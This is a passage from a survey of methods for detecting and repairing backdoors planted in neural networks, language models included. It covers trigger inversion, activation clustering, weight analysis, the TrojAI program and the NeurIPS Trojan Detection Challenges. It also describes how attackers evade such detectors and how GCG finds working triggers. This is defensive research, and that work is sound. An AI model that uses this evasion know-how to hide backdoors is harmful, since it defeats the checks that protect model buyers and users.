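over a set of clean images. The term ℓ measures how far the network f is from answering y, and |m| is the sum of all mask values. Without this penalty on size, the optimizer could cover every picture with a complete speed limit sign, which would work on an honest network too. The program adjusts the weight λ as it runs so that the patch still changes the answer for more than 99 percent of the images.

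After repeating the search for every class, the defender needs a rule for "unusually small". Suppose a network has ten classes and the mask sizes are 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from the median are 4.5, 1.5, 0.5, 2.5, 5.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 79.5, and their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Neural Cleanse divides each distance by this number times 1.4826, a constant that makes the result comparable to a count of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve:

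anomaly index = 79.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5) ≈ 21

A class is suspicious if it scores above 2 and has a small mask, so the last class clearly qualifies. The class with a mask of 95 scores 1.2. The mean and standard deviation would work much less well here because the outlier distorts both. The mean is 92 and the standard deviation is about 24, so the suspicious class would score only 3.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. They planted four of the backdoors with the BadNets method, using a white square that covered roughly 1 percent of the picture. The other two came from the researchers who developed the Trojan Attack and had triggers covering 7 percent. All six models scored above 3, and their clean versions all scored below 2.

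The detector made no errors, but the sample was very small. The two Trojan models share one clean original, so the test included only five different clean models. A detector that wrongly flags 45 percent of clean models would still correctly clear all five about one time in twenty.

In backdoored models, the method also flagged some classes that were not the backdoor's target, 23 in a face recognizer with 1,283 classes and one in a Trojan model. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of untargeted classes, or 29 out of 1,283, would be flagged by chance. Chance may not fully explain the result, though, because no class was flagged in the clean version of the face recognizer. Wang and colleagues argue that the flagged classes are easier to attack, which would make them similar to the natural backdoors that TrojAI later encountered.

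Checking the face recognizer took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for all classes, on one graphics processor. Stopping the search early for unpromising classes reduced the total to 1.3 hours and still found the right class. For the Trojan models, a full search could take up to 17 days.

The recovered triggers did not always match the planted ones. In this table, a completely covered pixel adds 1 to the size:

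| Model | Classes | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square faces | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark faces | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the original and looked roughly similar. In the two Trojan models, it appeared in a different place, looked different and was much smaller, so an analyst who searched logs of past inputs for it would probably miss the attacker's actual inputs. All six recovered triggers still worked on more than 97.5 percent of images, so every model was open to attack.

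Wang and colleagues used neuron activations to detect an attacker's inputs. They took the 1 percent of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the recovered trigger, and flagged any input that activated them strongly. When set to wrongly flag 5 percent of clean inputs, the filter missed less than 1.63 percent of the attacker's inputs to each BadNets model, 4.3 percent for one Trojan model and 28.5 percent for the other.

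### Finding poisoned pictures by their activations

Someone who has the training data can ask a different question, namely which pictures the attacker tampered with. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a poisoned network labels an ordinary speed limit sign and a marked stop sign the same way for different reasons. That difference should be visible in its activations even though the label is the same. Their method has four steps:

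1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training picture through it, record the activations of the last hidden layer, and sort them by label.
3. For each label, compress the activations to ten numbers per picture and split the pictures into two clusters.
4. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

The fourth step is necessary because the clustering program always makes two clusters, even for a clean class. Clean classes often split fairly evenly, but the most uneven split was 70 to 30, so cluster size alone is not a reliable sign of poison. The most reliable method was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and then use it to classify the pictures in that cluster. Suppose a cluster contains 100 pictures labeled "speed limit", and the new network classifies 2 of them as speed limits and 95 as stop signs. The score is 2/95, or about 0.02. A score below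 1 indicates poison, and the new network's most common answer, here "stop sign", identifies what the pictures really show.

Chen and colleagues tried this rule on ten poisoned classes, one of them from a text classifier, and on clean versions of the same classes. The poisoned classes scored at most 0.13 and the clean ones at least 3.54, so the rule caught every poisoned class without flagging a clean one. On MNIST with 10 percent poison, clustering put 99.97 percent of the pictures in the correct group. On US traffic signs, where the poisoned pictures were stop signs with a Post-it note, the figure was 100 percent with either 15 or 33 percent poison. The researchers could not get the sign network to learn the backdoor with 10 percent poison or less, so they could not test the method at those levels.

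For comparison, clustering the raw MNIST pixels correctly classified only 58.6 percent of images as clean or poisoned when 10 percent were poisoned. Labeling every image clean would have been 90 percent accurate. The network's activations therefore contain information about the attack that is hard to extract directly from the images.

Tran and colleagues, who also needed the training data, replaced the clusters with a calculation they call spectral signatures. For each label, they take the activations R(x) of every picture at a late layer, subtract the average R̄, and find the direction v in which the results vary most. Each picture then gets a score:

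score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose nine clean pictures measure −1, 0 or 1 along this direction, three of each, and one poisoned picture measures 10. The average is 1. Each picture's score is its squared distance from that average, so the clean pictures score 4, 1 or 0 and the poisoned one scores 81, and removing the pictures with the highest scores removes the poisoned one.

The method comes with a guarantee under certain conditions. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average activations of the clean and poisoned pictures, ε the share of poisoned ones, and σ² an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The scores separate the two groups, apart from a fraction smaller than ε of each, if

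‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

With σ = 1, the averages must be about 7.7 apart at 10 percent poison and about 24.5 apart at 1 percent. When fewer images are poisoned, the network's representations of them must therefore differ much more from those of clean images for the guarantee to apply.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added either 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In 27 of 36 runs, the cleaning left at most one poisoned image. The worst run left 57 of 250, but that backdoor had worked on only 74 percent of triggered images, and a weakly learned trigger probably leaves a weaker trace. After retraining, the highest success rate for any trigger was 8.3 percent, and a network trained without poisoned images made the same mistake on 8.0 percent of those triggered images.

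A defender cannot use spectral signatures to determine whether there was a backdoor at all. The procedure deletes the highest-scoring images from each class, removing 1.5 times the number the defender estimates were poisoned. With an estimate of 500, it removes 7,500 images across the ten classes, at least 7,000 of them clean. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where accuracy stayed between 92.2 and 93.0 percent, but rare but legitimate images could easily be among the top scorers. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) complained that the experiments did not test whether harmless outliers would mislead the algorithm. Tran and colleagues did merge cats and dogs into one varied class, where at most six poisoned images survived, but this tested for missed poison more than for false alarms.

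### Removing and stimulating neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (2018), co-written by two of the three BadNets researchers, describes a repair that a buyer can apply to any suspicious network. The buyer runs trusted clean images through the network and removes the neurons that stay inactive, stopping when accuracy drops to a limit she has chosen. She then briefly trains the remaining network on clean images.

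The sabotaged alarm shows why pruning might work. When t is 0, h₁ and h₂ each respond to at least one of the four ordinary sensor readings, but h₃ responds to none, so pruning removes it first. The alarm then works correctly again, even though nobody has worked out what h₃ was for.

Fine-pruning eliminated the backdoor in most experiments where the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer. For an attack that aimed for any wrong answer on traffic signs, it cut the success rate from 99 percent to 29 percent. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary ones, since the clean network in *BadNets* misread 18 percent of signs with a sticker. When the attacker had anticipated pruning, the success rate fell from 90 to 37 percent. Fine-pruning does not detect whether a network has a backdoor, so it has no false-alarm rate, but it would make clean networks less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that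 performance dropped rapidly when they tried it on their traffic-sign network.

Artificial brain stimulation (ABS), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2019, also examines individual neurons but is meant to determine whether a network has a backdoor. It feeds the network ordinary pictures, sets one neuron at a time to a range of values, and checks whether a high value pushes the output toward one class regardless of the picture. For each suspicious neuron, it then searches for an input pattern that activates the neuron and works as a trigger.

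The search for a pattern is essential because neurons that aren't part of a backdoor can also strongly influence the output. In the alarm, setting either h₂ or h₃ to 1 silences the output when only one sensor fires. An ordinary input can activate h₂ only if both sensors fire, which is a legitimate reason for silence, but the spare input t can activate h₃ without any change to the sensors.

Both fine-pruning and ABS depend on how a network distributes a backdoor among its neurons. Wang and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of neurons in one layer were enough to produce the attacker's answer, even with the rest switched off. Yet in the traffic-sign network they had to remove close to 30 percent of that layer to stop the attack, which suggests that many other neurons could also produce that answer. In the face recognizer with 1,283 classes, the layer had only 160 neurons. Removing enough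 of them to stop the attack reduced accuracy from 97.6 to 81.4 percent, because the same neurons also helped recognize faces correctly. Pruning a different layer avoided most of this loss, but the defender has to find the right layer by trial and error.

### Where the assumptions fail

Neural Cleanse searches for small triggers, and its developers also tested it on larger ones. In the traffic-sign network, a white-square trigger could not be distinguished from the masks of innocent classes once it was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19 percent of the image. The limit was 18 percent for digits and 39 percent for the largest set of YouTube faces. When a network has more classes, it generally takes a larger patch to make it confuse one class with another, so a larger trigger can still stand out. The sepia tone in TrojAI covers the whole image, which is far beyond any of these limits.

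The outlier test also assumes that most classes are clean. If six of the ten masks in the earlier example had a size of about 20, the median would also be about 20, and none of the six would look unusual. In the traffic-sign network, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. The search still recovered the correct trigger for each affected class, so an analyst who inspected the patches by eye could have noticed them. When a single class had nine triggers, one run found only one of them, and it took three rounds of detection and repair to bring all nine below a 5 percent success rate.

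Some backdoors act only on pictures from one class. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse detected triggers that worked on pictures of every class but missed those that worked on only one. In the missed cases, the real target was class 7, but the detector flagged classes 0, 1 and 2. Wang and colleagues had suggested checking every pair of source and target classes, and this worked for a single backdoor in MNIST. With 1,283 classes, there are about 1.6 million pairs, which would take about 278 days to check at 14.6 seconds each. They thought a more efficient search could avoid most of this work but did not evaluate one in detail.

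Neural Cleanse has also failed to detect backdoors whose triggers people can't see. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the highest anomaly index was 1.65 for one backdoored CIFAR-10 model and 0.81 for another, both below the threshold of 2. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes, Neural Cleanse flagged one model but failed to recover the true triggers. These results may overstate its weakness somewhat, because people who publish an attack benefit when the defense fails, and Neural Cleanse performs badly with the wrong settings. Methods that reconstruct triggers have a more basic problem with backdoors that target a few specific pictures. Zhu, Ning and colleagues note in a paper for the 2021 computer vision conference ICCV that such backdoors have no trigger to reconstruct.

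The methods that search training data assume that the attacker tampered with the images and that the defender trained the network, so they can't help someone who downloads a trained model. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to evade their defense, though they called for more work on the question. An attacker who controls the whole model has more freedom. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) argues that an attacker who knows a defense can adapt to it, and that no complete defense against such an attacker will exist.

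Despite these failures, Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. By then teams had adapted the basic search considerably, so this judgment applies more to the approach than to the 2019 version of Neural Cleanse. Reese and colleagues also found that a detector built for images often fails on language.

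### How much understanding a detector needs

None of these methods requires knowing what any neuron represents. Neural Cleanse uses the weights only to calculate how the output changes with each pixel, much as an attacker does when searching for an adversarial example. Activation clustering and spectral signatures use internal activations, which the comparison with raw pixels shows makes a large difference, but they don't interpret what those activations represent. This may be enough for a buyer who only wants to know whether a classifier has a backdoor.

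Some of the methods also produce evidence that a person can check. Chen and colleagues suggest displaying the pictures in each cluster side by side. In their example, a cluster labeled "speed limit" visibly consists of stop signs with Post-it notes. A person can also inspect a recovered trigger, and researchers later tested whether such triggers, including those from a variant called TABOR, help people. Both kinds of evidence show what the network does wrong, but not how its weights produce the error.

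Each detection method assumes that an attack will take a particular form, such as a small patch, a separate cluster or an inactive neuron. The lack of a deeper explanation matters most when a backdoor does not fit these assumptions. Someone who understood how the whole network worked would not have to guess in advance what to look for. Nobody reached that understanding for any of the classifiers in these experiments, and for some cryptographic backdoors even reading the weights would not help.

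Repairing a backdoored model is a harder test of understanding than detecting the backdoor, and the results are mixed. In the Trojan Square model, Wang and colleagues removed the 30 percent of neurons in one layer that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger then worked only 10.1 percent of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3 percent of the time. A defender with only the recovered trigger to test would have thought the repair nearly complete.

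Retraining with the same imperfect trigger worked much better. The researchers took a tenth of the original training data, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those pictures, kept the correct labels and trained the network for one pass. The success rate of the attacker's own trigger fell from 99.9 to 3.7 percent in Trojan Square, and ended near or below 6.7 percent in all six models. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Retraining on clean pictures alone left the four BadNets backdoors with success rates above 93 percent, so repairing those models required the recovered trigger, even though nobody had traced how the network recognized it.

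## Blind trials: the TrojAI program and open competitions

In most of the experiments above, the people who proposed a detector also chose the backdoors it had to find. In TrojAI, by contrast, evaluators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner laboratories built the models, and research teams under contract to IARPA wrote detectors for models they could not see. The program began in 2020, and an extension in 2022 added more kinds of AI and the repair of backdoored models.

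### Hidden models and sealed submissions

For each round, the evaluators trained clean and backdoored models for one task and usually divided them into three sets. They published the training set, kept the test set on NIST's computers for scoring, and held back the third to check whether teams had merely adapted to the test set through repeated submissions. A team could submit about every 12 hours.

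Teams submitted each program as a container, a single file that also holds all the software the program needs. NIST ran it in a virtual machine with no network connection and sent back the scores. Reese and colleagues explain that the aim was a tool that works unattended, and that sending the test models to the teams would have let people solve cases by hand.

| Type of model | Models built | Example of a planted behavior |
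|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers and question answering | 6,882 | A word or phrase changes the answer |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | A polygon on one kind of traffic sign changes its label |
| Cybersecurity classifiers | 2,568 | A harmful PDF with certain properties passes as harmless |
| Navigation agents | 1,912 | The agent enters lava after seeing a cross-shaped pattern |
| Object detectors | 918 | A patch makes one zebra disappear from the results |
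| Large language models | 194 | A correct answer turns into an advertisement |

The smallest models had a few short layers and the largest had 9 billion parameters. Many image triggers worked only under a condition, such as on one class of sign, in one part of the picture or in one color. The evaluators taught a model the condition by also putting the trigger on other classes during training and leaving those labels correct. They tried to give every model high accuracy and some resistance to adversarial examples, so that a detector would not flag ordinary errors as sabotage. Models on a public download site have not been prepared this way, so false alarms may well be more common there.

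The program first scored detectors by cross-entropy. For each model, the detector gives a probability that it has a backdoor, and the penalty is

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

A detector that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, and the evaluators set the target for an early round at about half that, 0.345. Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors severely. A detector that is always 99.9 percent sure and is correct on nine models in ten has an average loss of 0.69, no better than guessing. Limiting its answers to between 0.1 and 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.33, which meets the target, although the detector is still correct on the same models. Teams soon learned to limit their answers this way, and the program switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

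### How weight analysis works

Weight analysis treats the weights of a model as data and looks for patterns that backdoored models share. One such pattern can appear in the last layer, which has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends pictures of every kind to one class, that class has to accept a much wider range of features than the others, and positive weights tend to accumulate in its row. Suppose the rows of a four-class model add up to 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.2. Dixon's Q test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbor by the whole range:

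Q = (3.2 − 1.1) / (3.2 − 0.9) = 0.91

A value near 1 marks an outlier. A team at the University of California San Diego used this test, which needs no pictures and no search. It suits backdoors that affect every class and is probably less useful for the conditional triggers described above.

Other teams trained classifiers to recognize the pattern from examples. A team at ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley, computed simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. They also used the singular values of the weight matrices (which Reese and colleagues often call eigenvalues), the same kind of measure that revealed the hidden sizes of OpenAI's models. They then used labeled models to train an ordinary classifier to detect backdoors from combinations of these numbers.

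Singular values have the advantage of not depending on the order in which a file lists the units, which is arbitrary, as the work on extracting weights showed. In the sabotaged alarm, the output weights for h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 1, −2 and −1. If a vendor listed the same units as h₃, h₁, h₂, the output weights would be −1, 1 and −2, and the alarm would behave identically. A program that compared the two lists position by position would classify them as different models.

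Sorting removes this difference, since both lists become −2, −1, 1. But the sorted list no longer shows that the −1 belongs to the unit that t switches on.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which IARPA funded, concerns a method that uses the weights directly:

1. Turn each layer's weights into a list and rescale it. If a clean reference model is available, subtract its weights. If the models started from different random weights, sort each list.
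2. Test each layer's list separately and keep the 25 that best distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.
3. Within those, measure how well each single weight ranks the models, and keep the 1,000 weights whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the selected weights T. It gives the probability of a backdoor as p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b)), where training sets w and b.

With so many weights to choose from, some will separate the clean models from the backdoored ones by chance. Given ten models of each kind, a weight unrelated to the backdoor has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, with either group having the higher values. A network with 10 million independent weights would contain about a hundred such weights. The classifier's score on its own training models is therefore very weak evidence that it can detect backdoors.

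Whether sorting helps depends on how the models came about. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, an open competition, the organizers trained every model from random weights. These are the ROC-AUC values for its models and for the TrojAI image round of September 2022:

| Source | Network and task | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge | Small convolutional network, digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
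| 2022 challenge | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 2022 challenge | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2022 challenge | Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI | ResNet, street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI | Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

TrojAI teams generally worked on later models that started from the same pretrained network. The units of such models stay roughly in place during retraining, so a weight's position is informative, and sorting discards that information. The evidence that sorting hurts is mixed, though, because the method scored 0.99 with or without it across the whole TrojAI round. The challenge figures also come from about 25 models per task that the researchers held out themselves, because the organizers had not released the official test labels.

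### Results by round

Reese and colleagues report these ROC-AUC values for rounds from 2022 on. A dash means that they give no figure for that method.

| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on weights | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | – | – |
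| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Navigation, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Navigation with random lava, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

The two object detection rounds are the most informative. Between them, the linear classifier's score fell from 0.96 to about chance, while trigger inversion's hardly changed. The rounds had similar numbers of example models (144, then 121), so that does not explain the drop. The earlier round used two network designs and one image dataset, which suits a classifier that learns what a backdoor looks like in a particular design. The later round mixed several designs and datasets.

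Weight analysis can be very fast when it works. The ICSI team's program needed about ten minutes for the whole PDF round, but it took 34 hours on the object detection round of February 2023, where it extracted far more numbers.

The ICSI team found that, for one fixed dataset and trigger type, the classifier's detection accuracy decreased as the models grew. A large network can spread a backdoor across many tiny weight changes, which are harder to spot than the fewer, larger changes a small network needs. Larger models also give the classifier more numbers to learn from, so it needs more examples. The models differed in design as well as size, and some designs may reveal backdoors more than others, but the result fits the program's broader experience that trigger inversion did better as models became larger.

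The number of example models needed depends heavily on how varied they are. On small networks trained to recognize clothing, the linear method with sorting exceeded 0.95 with 20 examples. TopoTrigger, a trigger inversion method that also trains a classifier on the patterns it recovers, gained about 10 percentage points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in examples. TrojAI released 1,000 training models in June 2020 but only 12 in its language-model round of April 2024, and a few later rounds offered just one clean model and one backdoored model. A buyer who wants to use weight analysis normally has to produce her own examples, with backdoors similar to the one she is worried about.

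### Trigger inversion beyond pictures

Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse introduced, does not in principle need such a collection, but it has to search each model afresh. For object detectors the search is very large, because it must consider every pair of classes and many boxes in each picture. In August 2022, TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model, while existing scanners would have averaged 50 hours. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, starts with a few likely pairs of classes, optimizes a patch for a few steps, and then continues only with the boxes that respond most. It scanned a model in a few hundred seconds.

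Text poses a different problem because an optimizer can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel's brightness. The same team's PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The optimizer can adjust these gradually, raising the probability of words that push the model toward a wrong answer. This rarely recovers the exact phrase, so PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. Over 3,839 models, including some with newer kinds of attack, PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

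Results varied widely between teams that used the same general approach. In the image round of February 2021, three trigger inversion systems scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. Trigger inversion is also a rather loose category. Reese and colleagues include in it the method that achieved perfect scores on navigation agents, although that method does not look for a trigger. It measures how small changes in what an agent observes affect its decisions, which showed that a backdoored agent lacked the normal aversion to lava.

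For language models, the Purdue and Massachusetts team's BAIT looks for the attacker's planned output instead of the trigger. If a model has been trained to produce a fixed sentence, supplying its first word makes the second very likely, and so on to the end. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and flags the model if any of them leads to a long, unusually certain continuation. It scored a perfect 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024.

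That round was easier than it sounds. Its test set had 12 models, and its backdoors used fixed trigger phrases and fixed replies. The evaluators noticed that a backdoored model given the word "mercury" would complete the trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer", because the phrase was repeated so often during the poisoning. They therefore built later models that answer correctly and then add an advertisement related to the question, worded differently each time. Searching for one fixed sentence seems poorly suited to finding such a backdoor.

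### Why good scores did not carry over

The evaluators tested for overfitting by running detectors on the training, test and holdout sets of the February 2021 image round. One team's early submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and met the round's performance target. Scores were not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams do not seem to have used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test set.

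Detectors often adapted to a round in a broader sense. When the evaluators tested detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, one team's December 2020 detector did well on its own round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors became more general over time. Its best submissions to the February 2021 round also worked well on models from August 2020 and reasonably well on those from December.

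Changes in training settings can also undermine a detector. The evaluators recorded how each model was trained, including details of its trigger, and fitted a decision tree to predict a given detector's performance from these settings. They then estimated how much each setting shifts the tree's predictions. But the selected settings for the February 2021 round allow about 900 million combinations, and the evaluators had about 300 models to analyze, equivalent to 0.00003 percent of the combinations. A high score in a round is evidence about models similar to those 300. An attacker can also choose settings to evade a particular defense. TrojAI researchers at Indiana University developed GRASP, which changes how quickly a model's output varies around triggered inputs, and it evaded detectors that search for triggers by following gradients.

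Natural backdoors caused many false alarms. A search may find a small pattern that makes a clean model mistake one class for another, because the model relies on a few strong features to tell the two classes apart. This happened often in the August 2020 round, whose models had not received adversarial training. Ex-Ray, another tool from the Purdue team, filters out such cases by comparing two sets of neurons. For a patch that makes the model classify yield signs as stop signs, the first set distinguishes real yield signs from real stop signs, and the second distinguishes yield signs with the patch from those without it. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the patch as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent and that of ABS by 17 to 41 percent.

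The filter improves a competition score because flagging a clean model counts as an error. The model's owner might still want to know about the patch. An attacker might also evade the filter by building a trigger from features that already separate the two classes.

Weak backdoors can also be harder to detect. Patches that fool clean object detectors can succeed more than half the time, and the triggers that ODSCAN recovered from backdoored ones often succeeded only 50 to 70 percent of the time, so success rate alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of model. The evaluators also tested backdoor detectors on models whose backdoors had low attack success rates. Of four detectors that had scored 1.0 in a language-model round, the worst reportedly fell to about chance on 12 such models. In a question-answering round, the median drop in score was reportedly under 0.05. The effect seems to depend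 heavily on the task and the detector.

### What a warning is worth when backdoors are rare

When backdoors are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it flags 95 of the 100 with a backdoor and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 1 in 54 flagged models has a backdoor.

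A second test would help. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by weight analysis and then confirming suspicions by trigger inversion, which also produces a trigger to examine. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 90 backdoored models and 250 clean ones would still be flagged, so roughly one warning in four would be right. But the mistakes may well be related, since a poorly trained model could give unusual results on both tests.

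For half of the warnings to be correct with a single test, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1 percent. TrojAI could not have measured a rate that low, because its largest test set had 504 models, of which only about 250 were clean. Detectors with false-alarm rates of 0.1 percent and 0.2 percent would both most likely flag none of the clean models, although the second would produce twice as many false alarms in use.

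### The Trojan Detection Challenges

The Trojan Detection Challenges were open competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The organizers of the 2022 edition wanted to test detectors against backdoors designed to be hard to find. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes that edition's separate tracks for planting backdoors in image classifiers, detecting them and analyzing them. Entrants greatly improved on strong baselines at both detecting backdoors and reconstructing their triggers.

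The 2023 edition switched to language models, and entrants no longer had to determine whether a backdoor existed. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes a task in which entrants received a model with many planted exploits and had to reverse-engineer them. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* reports that a single model contained 1,000 triggers. Entrants also received the harmful text that the triggers produce, which a buyer would not have. In a separate track, which NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* calls red teaming, entrants had to elicit undesirable behavior from a model trained to avoid it.

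The organizers scored the recovered triggers in two ways. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measures how often a recovered trigger makes the model produce the harmful text. Recall measures how closely the recovered triggers match the planted ones, based on the short sequences of words they share. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives these results:

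| Method | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, best run | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Sentences drawn at random from text like the triggers | – | 0.14 |
| UAT, a baseline | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GBDA, a baseline | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ, a baseline | 0.052 | 0.105 |

GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, repeatedly swaps single tokens in a prompt for others that make the desired output more likely. The triggers it found worked almost every time, but they resembled the planted ones barely more than random sentences did. Many entrants reached a REASR close to 1. Someone who knows the harmful text can usually find some input that produces it, so a working trigger is weak evidence that they have found the attacker's trigger.

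*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), a paper from the competition, also concludes that high recall is much harder to achieve than high REASR. It raises the possibility that the organizers made the triggers easier to recover than a real attacker would, since cryptographic methods of hiding a backdoor exist for toy models and might extend to transformers. The recovered triggers would still have been of little use for finding an attacker's messages in old logs, like those recovered from two models in the Neural Cleanse tests.

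## Human trials: whether explanations help people find a flaw

TrojAI's scores do not measure whether the evidence behind a detector's warning would help a person. Researchers have built two kinds of tools to show people what a network reacts to. Saliency methods mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. Feature synthesis generates new pictures that push the network toward a chosen answer.

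### How a saliency map works

The simplest saliency method uses the gradient, which is how fast a class's score S changes when each input number changes slightly. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral baseline x̄, such as a black picture, and moves gradually to the real picture x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance each number moved:

score = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

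Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the class's score changes.

The sabotaged alarm is small enough that all three can be compared on it. It computes alarm = h₁ − 2h₂ − h₃, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + t − 1). Suppose the first sensor gives a weak reading (x₁ = 0.5), the second reads zero (x₂ = 0), and the trigger is on (t = 1). Then h₁ and h₃ are both 0.5 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 0 and the alarm stays silent.

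Near this point, the output equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + t − 1), which simplifies to 2x₂ − t + 1, so the gradient is 0 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and −1 for t. For integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros, the unit h₃ is off for the first two-thirds of the path and on for the last third. The average gradient is therefore 2/3 for x₁, which moved by 0.5, and −1/3 for t, which moved by 1. Occlusion sets one input at a time to 0, and only removing t changes the output, raising it from 0 to 0.5.

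| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (first sensor) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| x₂ (second sensor) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| t (trigger) | −1 | −0.33 | −0.5 |

The gradient ranks the second sensor highest because a signal there would raise h₁ and suppress h₃. This is correct, but it would lead an analyst to the wrong input. Only occlusion singles out t, and it would also fail if the attacker had added a second trigger that could silence the alarm on its own, because covering one trigger would leave the other to keep the alarm silent.

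All three methods need the triggered input. If t is 0 and the sensors read the same, h₃ is off and every method gives t a score of zero, so a saliency map of an ordinary input contains no sign of the backdoor.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. A saliency map of a bird often highlights the bird, which makes it look like a good explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had doubts because an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a network, produces very similar pictures.

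"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used two tests. The first replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency map with the original after each step. The second trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that can help with debugging should produce clearly different maps in both cases.

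The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomized. An analyst using it could therefore get much the same map from a sabotaged network as from an untrained one.

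The signs of the integrated gradients scores stopped correlating with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird was still visible. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline largely to the method's multiplication by the input. In the alarm, x₂ is 0, so integrated gradients would give it a score of 0 whatever the weights were. With a black baseline, every black pixel around a handwritten digit also scores 0, so the map keeps the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone judging by eye could mistake the map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

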